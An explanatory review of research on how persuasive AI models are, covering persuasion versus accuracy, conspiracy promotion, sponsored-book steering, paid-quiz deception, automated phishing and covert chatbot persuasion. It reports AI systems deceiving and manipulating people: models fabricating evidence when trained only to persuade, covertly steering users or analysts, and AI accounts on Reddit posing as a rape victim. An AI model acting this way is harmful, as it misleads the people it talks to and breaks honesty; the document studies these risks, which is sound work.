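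A comparison with political advertising also suggests that AI is becoming more persuasive. The same group had earlier found that Claude 3.5 was about as persuasive as campaign advertisements. In August 2025, the average model shifted the views of 20% of people on immigration, compared with 14% for a video by a human advocate. On the minimum wage, the model shifted 14% and the human video 6%, but the researchers took the human figure from their earlier study and lowered it from about 10% to suit the new participants.

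In the first two experiments of the 2026 contests against experts, AI moved opinion by 13.9 points, compared with 10.6 points in the *Science* study with the same kind of instruction. Better models may explain the difference, but the 2026 conversations were also longer and covered only the ten policies the debaters had picked. None of these tests covers models released since May 2026.

Chen and colleagues' results also complicate the idea that AI persuades mainly by supplying facts. The instruction to use facts made Claude and Grok more persuasive but cut GPT-5's effect from 20% to 11%. Conversations with more sources and numbers were no more persuasive than those with fewer. Opinions moved most in conversations where the model suggested an action, such as phoning a state representative. But Chen and colleagues warn that the suggestion may not have caused the change, since a model may suggest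 an action only after the person has started to agree.

### Persuasion and accuracy

The *Science* team used a model with web search to check 466,769 claims, and its ratings agreed well with professional fact-checkers' ratings. The model rated 81% of the claims as accurate. However, the changes that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. That version was 12.5 percentage points less accurate than the August 2024 version, which was less persuasive. When the researchers combined everything to maximize persuasion, 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

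*How do AI models persuade?*, the UK AI Security Institute's summary of the study, suggests that a model making many claims eventually runs out of reliable ones. If so, false claims are a by-product of saying more rather than the reason people change their minds. The researchers tested this by telling a Llama model to make things up, and it became no more persuasive. But the instruction raised its share of false claims by only 2.5 percentage points, which is too small a change to show much about whether false claims persuade people.

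The trade-off is more severe for some models than others, since accuracy varied widely in the 2026 contests even though every model had the same instruction to provide information. Listeners don't seem to respond less favorably to inaccurate persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and listeners' sense that the persuader had made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, so developers who want accuracy can't rely on listeners to favor it.

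Training a model only to change minds can make it much less honest. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), Wei, Desai and colleagues had small Qwen models act as prosecutors in historical cases from London's Old Bailey. Another model played the juror and, after each of three exchanges, reported how likely it was to convict. Training rewarded the prosecutor for raising that probability, whether or not its evidence was real.

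One prosecutor raised a juror's probability of guilt, which started at 10%, by 49 points before training and 86 points afterwards. Invented claims rose from about one per case to more than six. The trained models also became worse at recognising their own inventions, so at least some were probably mistakes rather than deliberate lies. Real jurors would presumably be much harder to move from 10% to 96%, so the study is better evidence of what such training rewards than of how persuasive it would make a model with people.

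Wei and colleagues got the best balance by telling the model which methods were acceptable, training it briefly on honest examples and penalising dishonest methods. Teaching it only to detect fabrications didn't reliably help. Honest methods such as logical argument were also associated with larger changes in the juror's belief, which suggests that a model can become more persuasive without lying if its training distinguishes honest methods from dishonest ones.

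### Conversations, voice and video

AI is more persuasive in conversation than in a single message. In the *Science* study, a 200-word message from GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points, and a conversation with it moved opinion by about 9. For GPT-4.5, the figures were 6.9 and 10.5. But a message of that length takes about a minute to read, while the conversations took about nine minutes. A campaign with only a minute of someone's attention could use a message and would get about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation.

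Researchers know much less about voice and video. *Whale You Go Green?* (Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn, 2026) randomly assigned 576 Americans to a text chatbot, one of four talking avatars or no conversation. The avatars were a beluga whale, an unnamed woman, and likenesses of Greta Thunberg and Emma Watson. People who talked to any of the avatars chose more sustainable products afterwards than those who used the chatbot, which had almost no effect.

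That result is promising for spoken AI, but the test may have favoured it. The researchers told every version to give figures mostly when asked, which removed one of text's main advantages. The avatars had both a voice and a face, so we can't tell which mattered. Nobody bought anything, and only the whale changed environmental attitudes compared with no conversation.

Earlier findings on avatars are mixed. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn cite one study in which an avatar felt more present but didn't reliably lead people to choose healthier snacks, and another in which text, voice and avatar versions of the same program had similar effects. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite an experiment in which attentive, non-judgmental listening did not make video conversations between people more persuasive. Speech may help AI more by reaching people who would never type for ten minutes than by making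 its arguments stronger.

### The case for a ceiling

The clearest limit on AI's persuasiveness is people's attention. In the 2026 contests, AI wrote about 1,800 words in a typical 14-minute conversation, which would take about seven minutes to read at an ordinary speed. The same person couldn't read five times as much in that time, so a future model would have to choose its arguments better. Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that online content varies far more in how many people see it than in how persuasive it is, so reach may matter more than skill.

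Another possible limit is that some people won't change their minds whatever they hear. If persuadable people move first, further gains have to come from more stubborn people. Among people who opposed a policy at the start, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to human persuaders. That leaves 52% whom AI did not win over, and nobody knows how many of them a better argument would persuade.

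The small benefit of personal tailoring is also a reason to expect a ceiling on how persuasive AI can become. If most people respond to the same arguments, even perfect information about a listener won't make a model much more persuasive.

### The case for further gains

Repeated conversations could have a larger effect than a single one. Suppose a conversation each month moves someone by 10 points, and 40% of the total effect survives until the next, about what the *Science* team found after one month. The effect after each conversation would be 10 points, then 14, then 15.6, and would level off at 10/(1 − 0.4), or about 16.7. Repetition would therefore add at most two-thirds to the effect of one conversation, even if the model never ran out of good arguments. But repetition might also help people remember what they have heard, which would raise the limit. *Talk2AI* (2026) provides a dataset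 of more than 30,000 turns from repeated persuasive conversations, which researchers can use to study these questions.

A model that remembers its listener could also learn from its failures. *MERIT* (2026) describes a system for selling insurance that records past conversations, which appeals worked on each type of customer, and how customers negotiated. These records are more useful than a customer's age or party because they show how customers respond to persuasion. Still, the weak results for tailoring are a reason not to expect too much from such records.

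Training on outcomes seems the most likely source of large gains. The *Science* team's method could only select from replies a model would have written anyway, whereas reinforcement learning changes what the model writes. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) reports that rewarding a model for the change in belief after each turn works better than rewarding only the final result. But Wei and colleagues' large gains came from persuading another model, so large gains with people are still a guess.

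The outcome developers train on also matters. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, the strategies that changed opinions most weren't the ones that changed behaviour most, and the correlation between the two effects across eight strategies was only 0.18. A model could therefore become much better at changing questionnaire answers without becoming any better at getting people to act.

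## Persuasion against people's own interests and outside experiments

AI's wins over debaters don't directly test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion, because changing an opinion about museum objects or the state pension doesn't harm the listener. In a direct test, both AI and trained people would try to get others to do something that left them worse off. Experiments on false beliefs, petitions, purchases, paid quizzes and fraudulent emails come closer to this, though few include trained people.

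Ethics is part of the reason. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, argue that researchers can't defend causing real harm to participants. Their team at Google DeepMind instead told Gemini 3 Pro to steer people covertly on finance, health or public policy, then asked those people to commit money to their choice. The model changed beliefs and behaviour among the 10,101 participants in the United States, Britain and India. But the comparison group read one-sided information cards, so the study shows how a conversation with the model compares with written text, not with a human manipulator. How often the model used manipulative tactics didn't reliably predict its success, so counting those tactics is a poor way to measure the danger.

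### False beliefs

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discuss it with a language model, which argued either for or against the theory. In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when it argued for the theory and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The ordinary version promoted conspiracies just as readily and nearly as effectively.

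Telling the ordinary version to use only accurate arguments cut its effect to 4.6 points. In about 15% of those conversations, it didn't argue for the theory at all and often argued against it. In the rest, it could still mislead people by choosing which facts to present and leaving out context.

Among newer models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the conspiracy by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the conspiracy despite being instructed to argue for it, and lowered belief by 14 points. Whether someone can use a model to promote a conspiracy therefore depends a good deal on how its developer trained it.

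The last experiment also looked at whether people would act on their beliefs. They drafted a social media post and said how likely they would be to share it. Arguing against a conspiracy cut the share who would post in its favour by 24 percentage points. Arguing for it raised that share by at most 9 points, which could have been chance. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful when sharing something false could damage their reputation. That fits the idea that listeners resist more when acting on a belief might harm them, although nobody published the posts.

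A second conversation that rebutted the false claims lowered belief to below its starting level. This is encouraging for fact-checkers, but later corrections help fraud victims less, because a swindler needs them to believe only until they pay. The experiments included no human persuaders, so they can't show whether a practised conspiracy theorist would have been more persuasive than the AI.

### Why opinions and actions come apart

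*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* measured people's actions in two experiments. AI models tried to get 14,779 British adults to sign one of eight real petitions, which meant going to a separate website and entering a name and email address. The conversations raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first experiment, people also gave about 8 pence more to the group behind the petition.

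Across 15 combinations of model and instructions, the effect on opinions was almost uncorrelated with the effect on signing (0.05). Versions in which people felt they had learned more changed opinions more (a correlation of 0.87) but did not increase signing more (−0.15). Giving facts about the issue was the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures, raising signing by 16.2 points. Helping people plan how they would act raised it by 21.2 points, and a mixture of all the techniques raised it by 23.7.

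The two effects probably came mostly from different people. Opinions changed mainly among those who didn't support the cause, while signing rose mainly among those who did. Someone who already favours nuclear disarmament doesn't need more facts about warheads, but may need a push to fill in the form now. An opponent may concede a point and still not want to sign.

The lack of a correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because with only 15 combinations the true value could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.55, and signing varied so little between strategies that a relationship would be hard to detect. The difference in who moved is more informative. It also limits how much we can learn from the petitions about the 2025 prediction, since AI mostly got people to do things they already approved of.

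### Selling books

A shop that pays for recommendations may have interests that conflict with the customer's. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) invited 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book to receive. They secretly marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. Some people used an ordinary search page that put sponsored books near the top, and others talked to one of five leading AI models. The table shows how often people chose a sponsored book and how accurately they identified the books the system had promoted.

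| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with warnings and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Choosing at random would give a rate of 20%, so the search page had almost no effect, while the persuasive chatbot roughly tripled the rate. Hiding the persuasion made it a third less effective, but it still worked on many people who did not know it was happening.

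The labels made no clear difference. By contrast, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* estimated that telling people about a chatbot's persuasive intent and showing them its instructions weakened its effect on all 60 policy issues. Shoppers may mind less because a sponsored novel can still be a good one, whereas someone who learns that a chatbot was instructed to change their politics has a reason to resist.

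It isn't clear that taking a sponsored book left anyone worse off. The researchers picked the sponsored books at random, so they were no worse on average than the others. When offered $1 for their book, people who had talked to a persuasive chatbot kept it about as often as everyone else, roughly a third of the time. About one in seven of those who kept their book changed their minds after learning which books the chatbot had promoted. The stakes were also very low, since nearly everyone in a pilot took the cash when the offer was $2.

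The 61% is therefore strong evidence that AI can redirect a choice between similar things, but weak evidence that it can sell people something they will regret. A search page is also easy to outperform, and a good bookseller with the same instructions might have done as well as the chatbot.

### Mistakes that cost money

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) compared AI and human persuaders on a task where being persuaded could reduce the listener's earnings. They paid 888 people for correct answers in a ten-question quiz on trivia, misleading puzzles and forecasts. Most had a live chat partner, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another participant. For each question, the partner was assigned to argue for the right answer or the wrong one, and human partners earned money each time they succeeded. The quiz-takers knew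 only that their partner might be a person or an AI and might not be helpful.

| Partner | Correct when the partner argued for the right answer | Correct when the partner argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.2% | 70.2% |
| Paid person | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

People gave about 15 fewer correct answers per hundred when Claude was trying to mislead them, and about 8 fewer when a human persuader was. That is a large difference, and the Claude model was already old by 2026. In a follow-up experiment, DeepSeek v3 was not clearly more persuasive than people overall, but it was still better than they were at misleading. This second comparison is less reliable because the human results came from the earlier experiment.

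Claude's lead over human persuaders was about 13 points on the first question and shrank by about a point with each one after that, which would leave it roughly 4 points ahead by the tenth. The human persuaders didn't become less persuasive as the quiz went on. Quiz-takers seem to have learned to distrust Claude, because they followed it much less often after confidently rejecting one of its wrong answers. There was no such drop after they rejected a wrong answer from a human partner.

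The decline in the quiz may not carry over to frauds that take weeks, because the quiz forced Claude to lie about half the time, while a swindler can tell the truth for a month and lie once. If it does carry over, AI might do badly at these frauds, since the victim has many chances to catch a lie.

The main weakness of the experiment as a test of the prediction is that the human persuaders had no special training, though they had a financial incentive to try hard. They also wrote about 14 words per question, compared with Claude's 70. In the later contests on policy opinions, AI's lead over elite debaters was a little over half its lead over ordinary online workers. If expertise helps as much in deception, Claude's lead over professionals would be much smaller.

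What counts as acting against self-interest is also debatable. The quiz-takers thought their wrong answers were right, so they did not knowingly give up money. But most victims of fraud also think they are about to gain, and a prediction that excluded them would leave out most of what people fear from persuasive AI.

### Fraudulent emails

Experiments on phishing, in which a fake message tries to get someone to click a harmful link, do include human experts. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) sent harmless imitations to 101 participants. Generic messages got 12% of recipients to click. Personalised messages from human experts and fully automated AI messages each got 54%, and AI messages that a person had checked got 56%.

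This looks like a tie, but with about 25 people in each group, the data would also fit a lead of more than 25 points for either side. An earlier test by IBM was larger and slightly favoured people. Carruthers (2023), in *AI vs. human deceit*, reported that 14% of employees at an outside healthcare organisation clicked a link in an email written by IBM's specialists, and 11% clicked one in an email written with ChatGPT. Each side wrote only one email, so the gap may reflect those particular emails more than the skill of whoever wrote them. The test also predates the models that beat the debaters.

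After clicking a link, a fraud victim usually still has to type in a password or approve a payment, and may grow suspicious before doing so. The table lists the evidence roughly by how close each task is to the one in the prediction.

| What people did | Cost to them | AI's effect | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed a policy opinion | None | 4.6 points more than people | Elite debaters |
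| Believed a conspiracy theory | A false belief | 12 to 23 points with most models | None |
| Signed a petition | A few minutes and an email address | 13 to 20 points | None |
| Gave to charity | Part of a £1 bonus | 15 points more than people | Professional canvassers |
| Chose a sponsored book | Little or nothing | 61%, against 22% with search | None |
| Gave a wrong answer in a paid quiz | A chance of a reward | 15 points, against 8 for people | Paid but untrained people |
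| Clicked a link in a fake email | A risk of theft, had the email been real | 54%, the same as people in the 2024 test | Experts |

AI has clearly beaten trained people only at changing opinions and getting small gifts, and Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion covers neither. AI has beaten untrained people at getting others to make costly mistakes, and in small or old tests it has come close to experts at the first step of a fraud. None of these experiments had AI and trained persuaders compete to make people accept a serious loss. The prediction therefore hasn't been refuted, mostly because researchers can't ethically run the test needed to refute it.

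### Eight weeks of covert argument

In nearly all of these experiments, people agreed to a conversation lasting several minutes. Most chatbot users never agree to a political argument, so a company or government that wanted to influence them would have to insert political arguments into conversations about other topics.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested covert AI persuasion with 3,160 people. One group used a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue subtly against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. A second group used the same chatbot without the instruction. A third group did the same as the second, then had one openly persuasive conversation.

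Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the covert argument shifted answers by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into an open argument.

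The result could mean that hidden arguments are weak or that they rarely came up. Suppose only one user in ten mentioned the policy, and the chatbot moved each of those users by 10 points. The average across the whole group would be 1 point, the same as if everyone had heard the argument and moved by 1 point. The distinction hardly matters for a campaign, which can't make people bring up tax policy. It matters more for a company that could have its chatbot raise the subject, although users would then be more likely to notice.

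Covert influence can be much stronger when people ask an AI for advice on the very decision it is meant to influence. OBOZ.UA's *ШІ непомітно маніпулює нашими рішеннями* (roughly, "AI imperceptibly manipulates our decisions") describes an Anthropic experiment with 50 professional analysts. The analysts used an AI agent to evaluate a programme for farmers and made four technical choices, each between two reasonable options. A coin toss decided which option the agent would favour.

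The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Those who initially preferred the other option switched in 60% of cases, while those who already agreed with the agent switched in only 6%. Most analysts borrowed the agent's arguments, but only 15% said so.

Both options were defensible, so following the agent wasn't a mistake, and the researchers had made the agent's preferences stronger than usual. Even so, the result differs sharply from that of the eight-week study. The analysts consulted the AI about every decision and often had no firm view beforehand. People are probably more exposed to this kind of influence when choosing a pension or a medical treatment than when deciding how to vote.

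### Persuasion in real settings

The best-known field experiment took place on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. For *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), researchers from Zurich secretly ran AI accounts there, then dropped the study after an outcry. Linch reports that the AI ranked at the 98th percentile of the forum's users at changing minds. The accounts also lied about who they were, with one posing as a rape victim and another as a trauma counsellor. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analyses the accounts' tactics.

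Linch thinks the deception makes the result more realistic, because people who use AI for harmful persuasion will lie too. That seems right. But the forum's users had asked to hear the other side, which removes the hardest part of persuading a stranger, and they lost nothing by changing their minds. The users the AI outranked weren't professionals, though some had presumably had a lot of practice.

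Evidence from elections is thinner. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports on experiments before national votes in the United States, Canada and Poland. After talking to a partisan chatbot, about one person in ten in Canada and Poland changed how they said they would vote, as did about one in 25 in the United States. The participants knew they were talking to an AI. Senior author David Rand points out that people may not vote the way they say they will.

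Ordinary chatbots were much more cautious in the 2026 midterms. For CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), researchers had 160 people in five states put the same questions to their own ChatGPT accounts in the last four days of the campaign. Only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice recommended a candidate. When ChatGPT could draw on its memory of earlier chats, its answers leaned slightly towards the user's party, by about a tenth of a standard deviation. This may harden existing views, but it is unlikely to swing an election because it pushes Democrats and Republicans in opposite directions. These figures are preliminary and describe what ChatGPT wrote rather than how anyone voted.

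Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that there is no evidence of AI persuasion outside experiments, even though every campaign and intelligence agency can get the technology. Linch places current AI somewhere between an average person and an average professional at persuasion, in a broad sense that includes building relationships and attracting attention.

This is a reasonable correction to the laboratory results, but successful covert persuasion would leave few traces, so we should expect to see less of it than there is. And if campaigns haven't found a way to get voters into long conversations with a chatbot, we can't infer from the lack of visible effects how persuasive the chatbot would be in those conversations.

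### Reach against strength

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, separate these two steps. A voter has to receive a message before accepting it, so roughly

people won over = people approached × share who take part × change among those who do.

Suppose a campaign invites a million voters to chat with an AI, 1% agree, and the conversation raises support among them by 10 percentage points. The campaign wins over 1,000 people. If 800,000 of the same voters see an advertisement that raises support among them by half a point, it wins over 4,000 people, four times as many as the conversation, even though its effect per person is one-twentieth as large.

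Whether AI outperforms humans at persuasion can depend on cost. Chen and colleagues estimated that persuading one voter would cost $48 to $74 with AI and about $100 with conventional methods, including the cost of getting people's attention. But they also found conventional methods much easier to expand, and a cheap method can't decide a national election if it reaches few people.

Repetition matters too, because the effects of a conversation fade. If a conversation in the spring moves someone by 10 points and 85% of that effect fades by polling day, 1.5 points remain. A much weaker message that moves the same person by 2 points on the last day would have a larger effect on the vote. Whoever can reach people again at the right moment therefore has an advantage, and a chatbot that people open every day is well placed to do that.

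The eight-week experiment is therefore more reassuring about campaigns than about the companies that run popular chatbots. An effect of one percentage point is tiny for each user, but across 50 million users it would amount to 500,000 people. If the shift is real and lasts until a close election, it could change the result.

Fraud depends even more on reach, because a swindler doesn't need to convince most people. A swindler who approaches 50 people and succeeds with 2% of them finds one victim, while a program that approaches 100,000 people and succeeds with only 0.5% finds 500. The program would be less persuasive, so it wouldn't contradict Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, but it would do far more harm.
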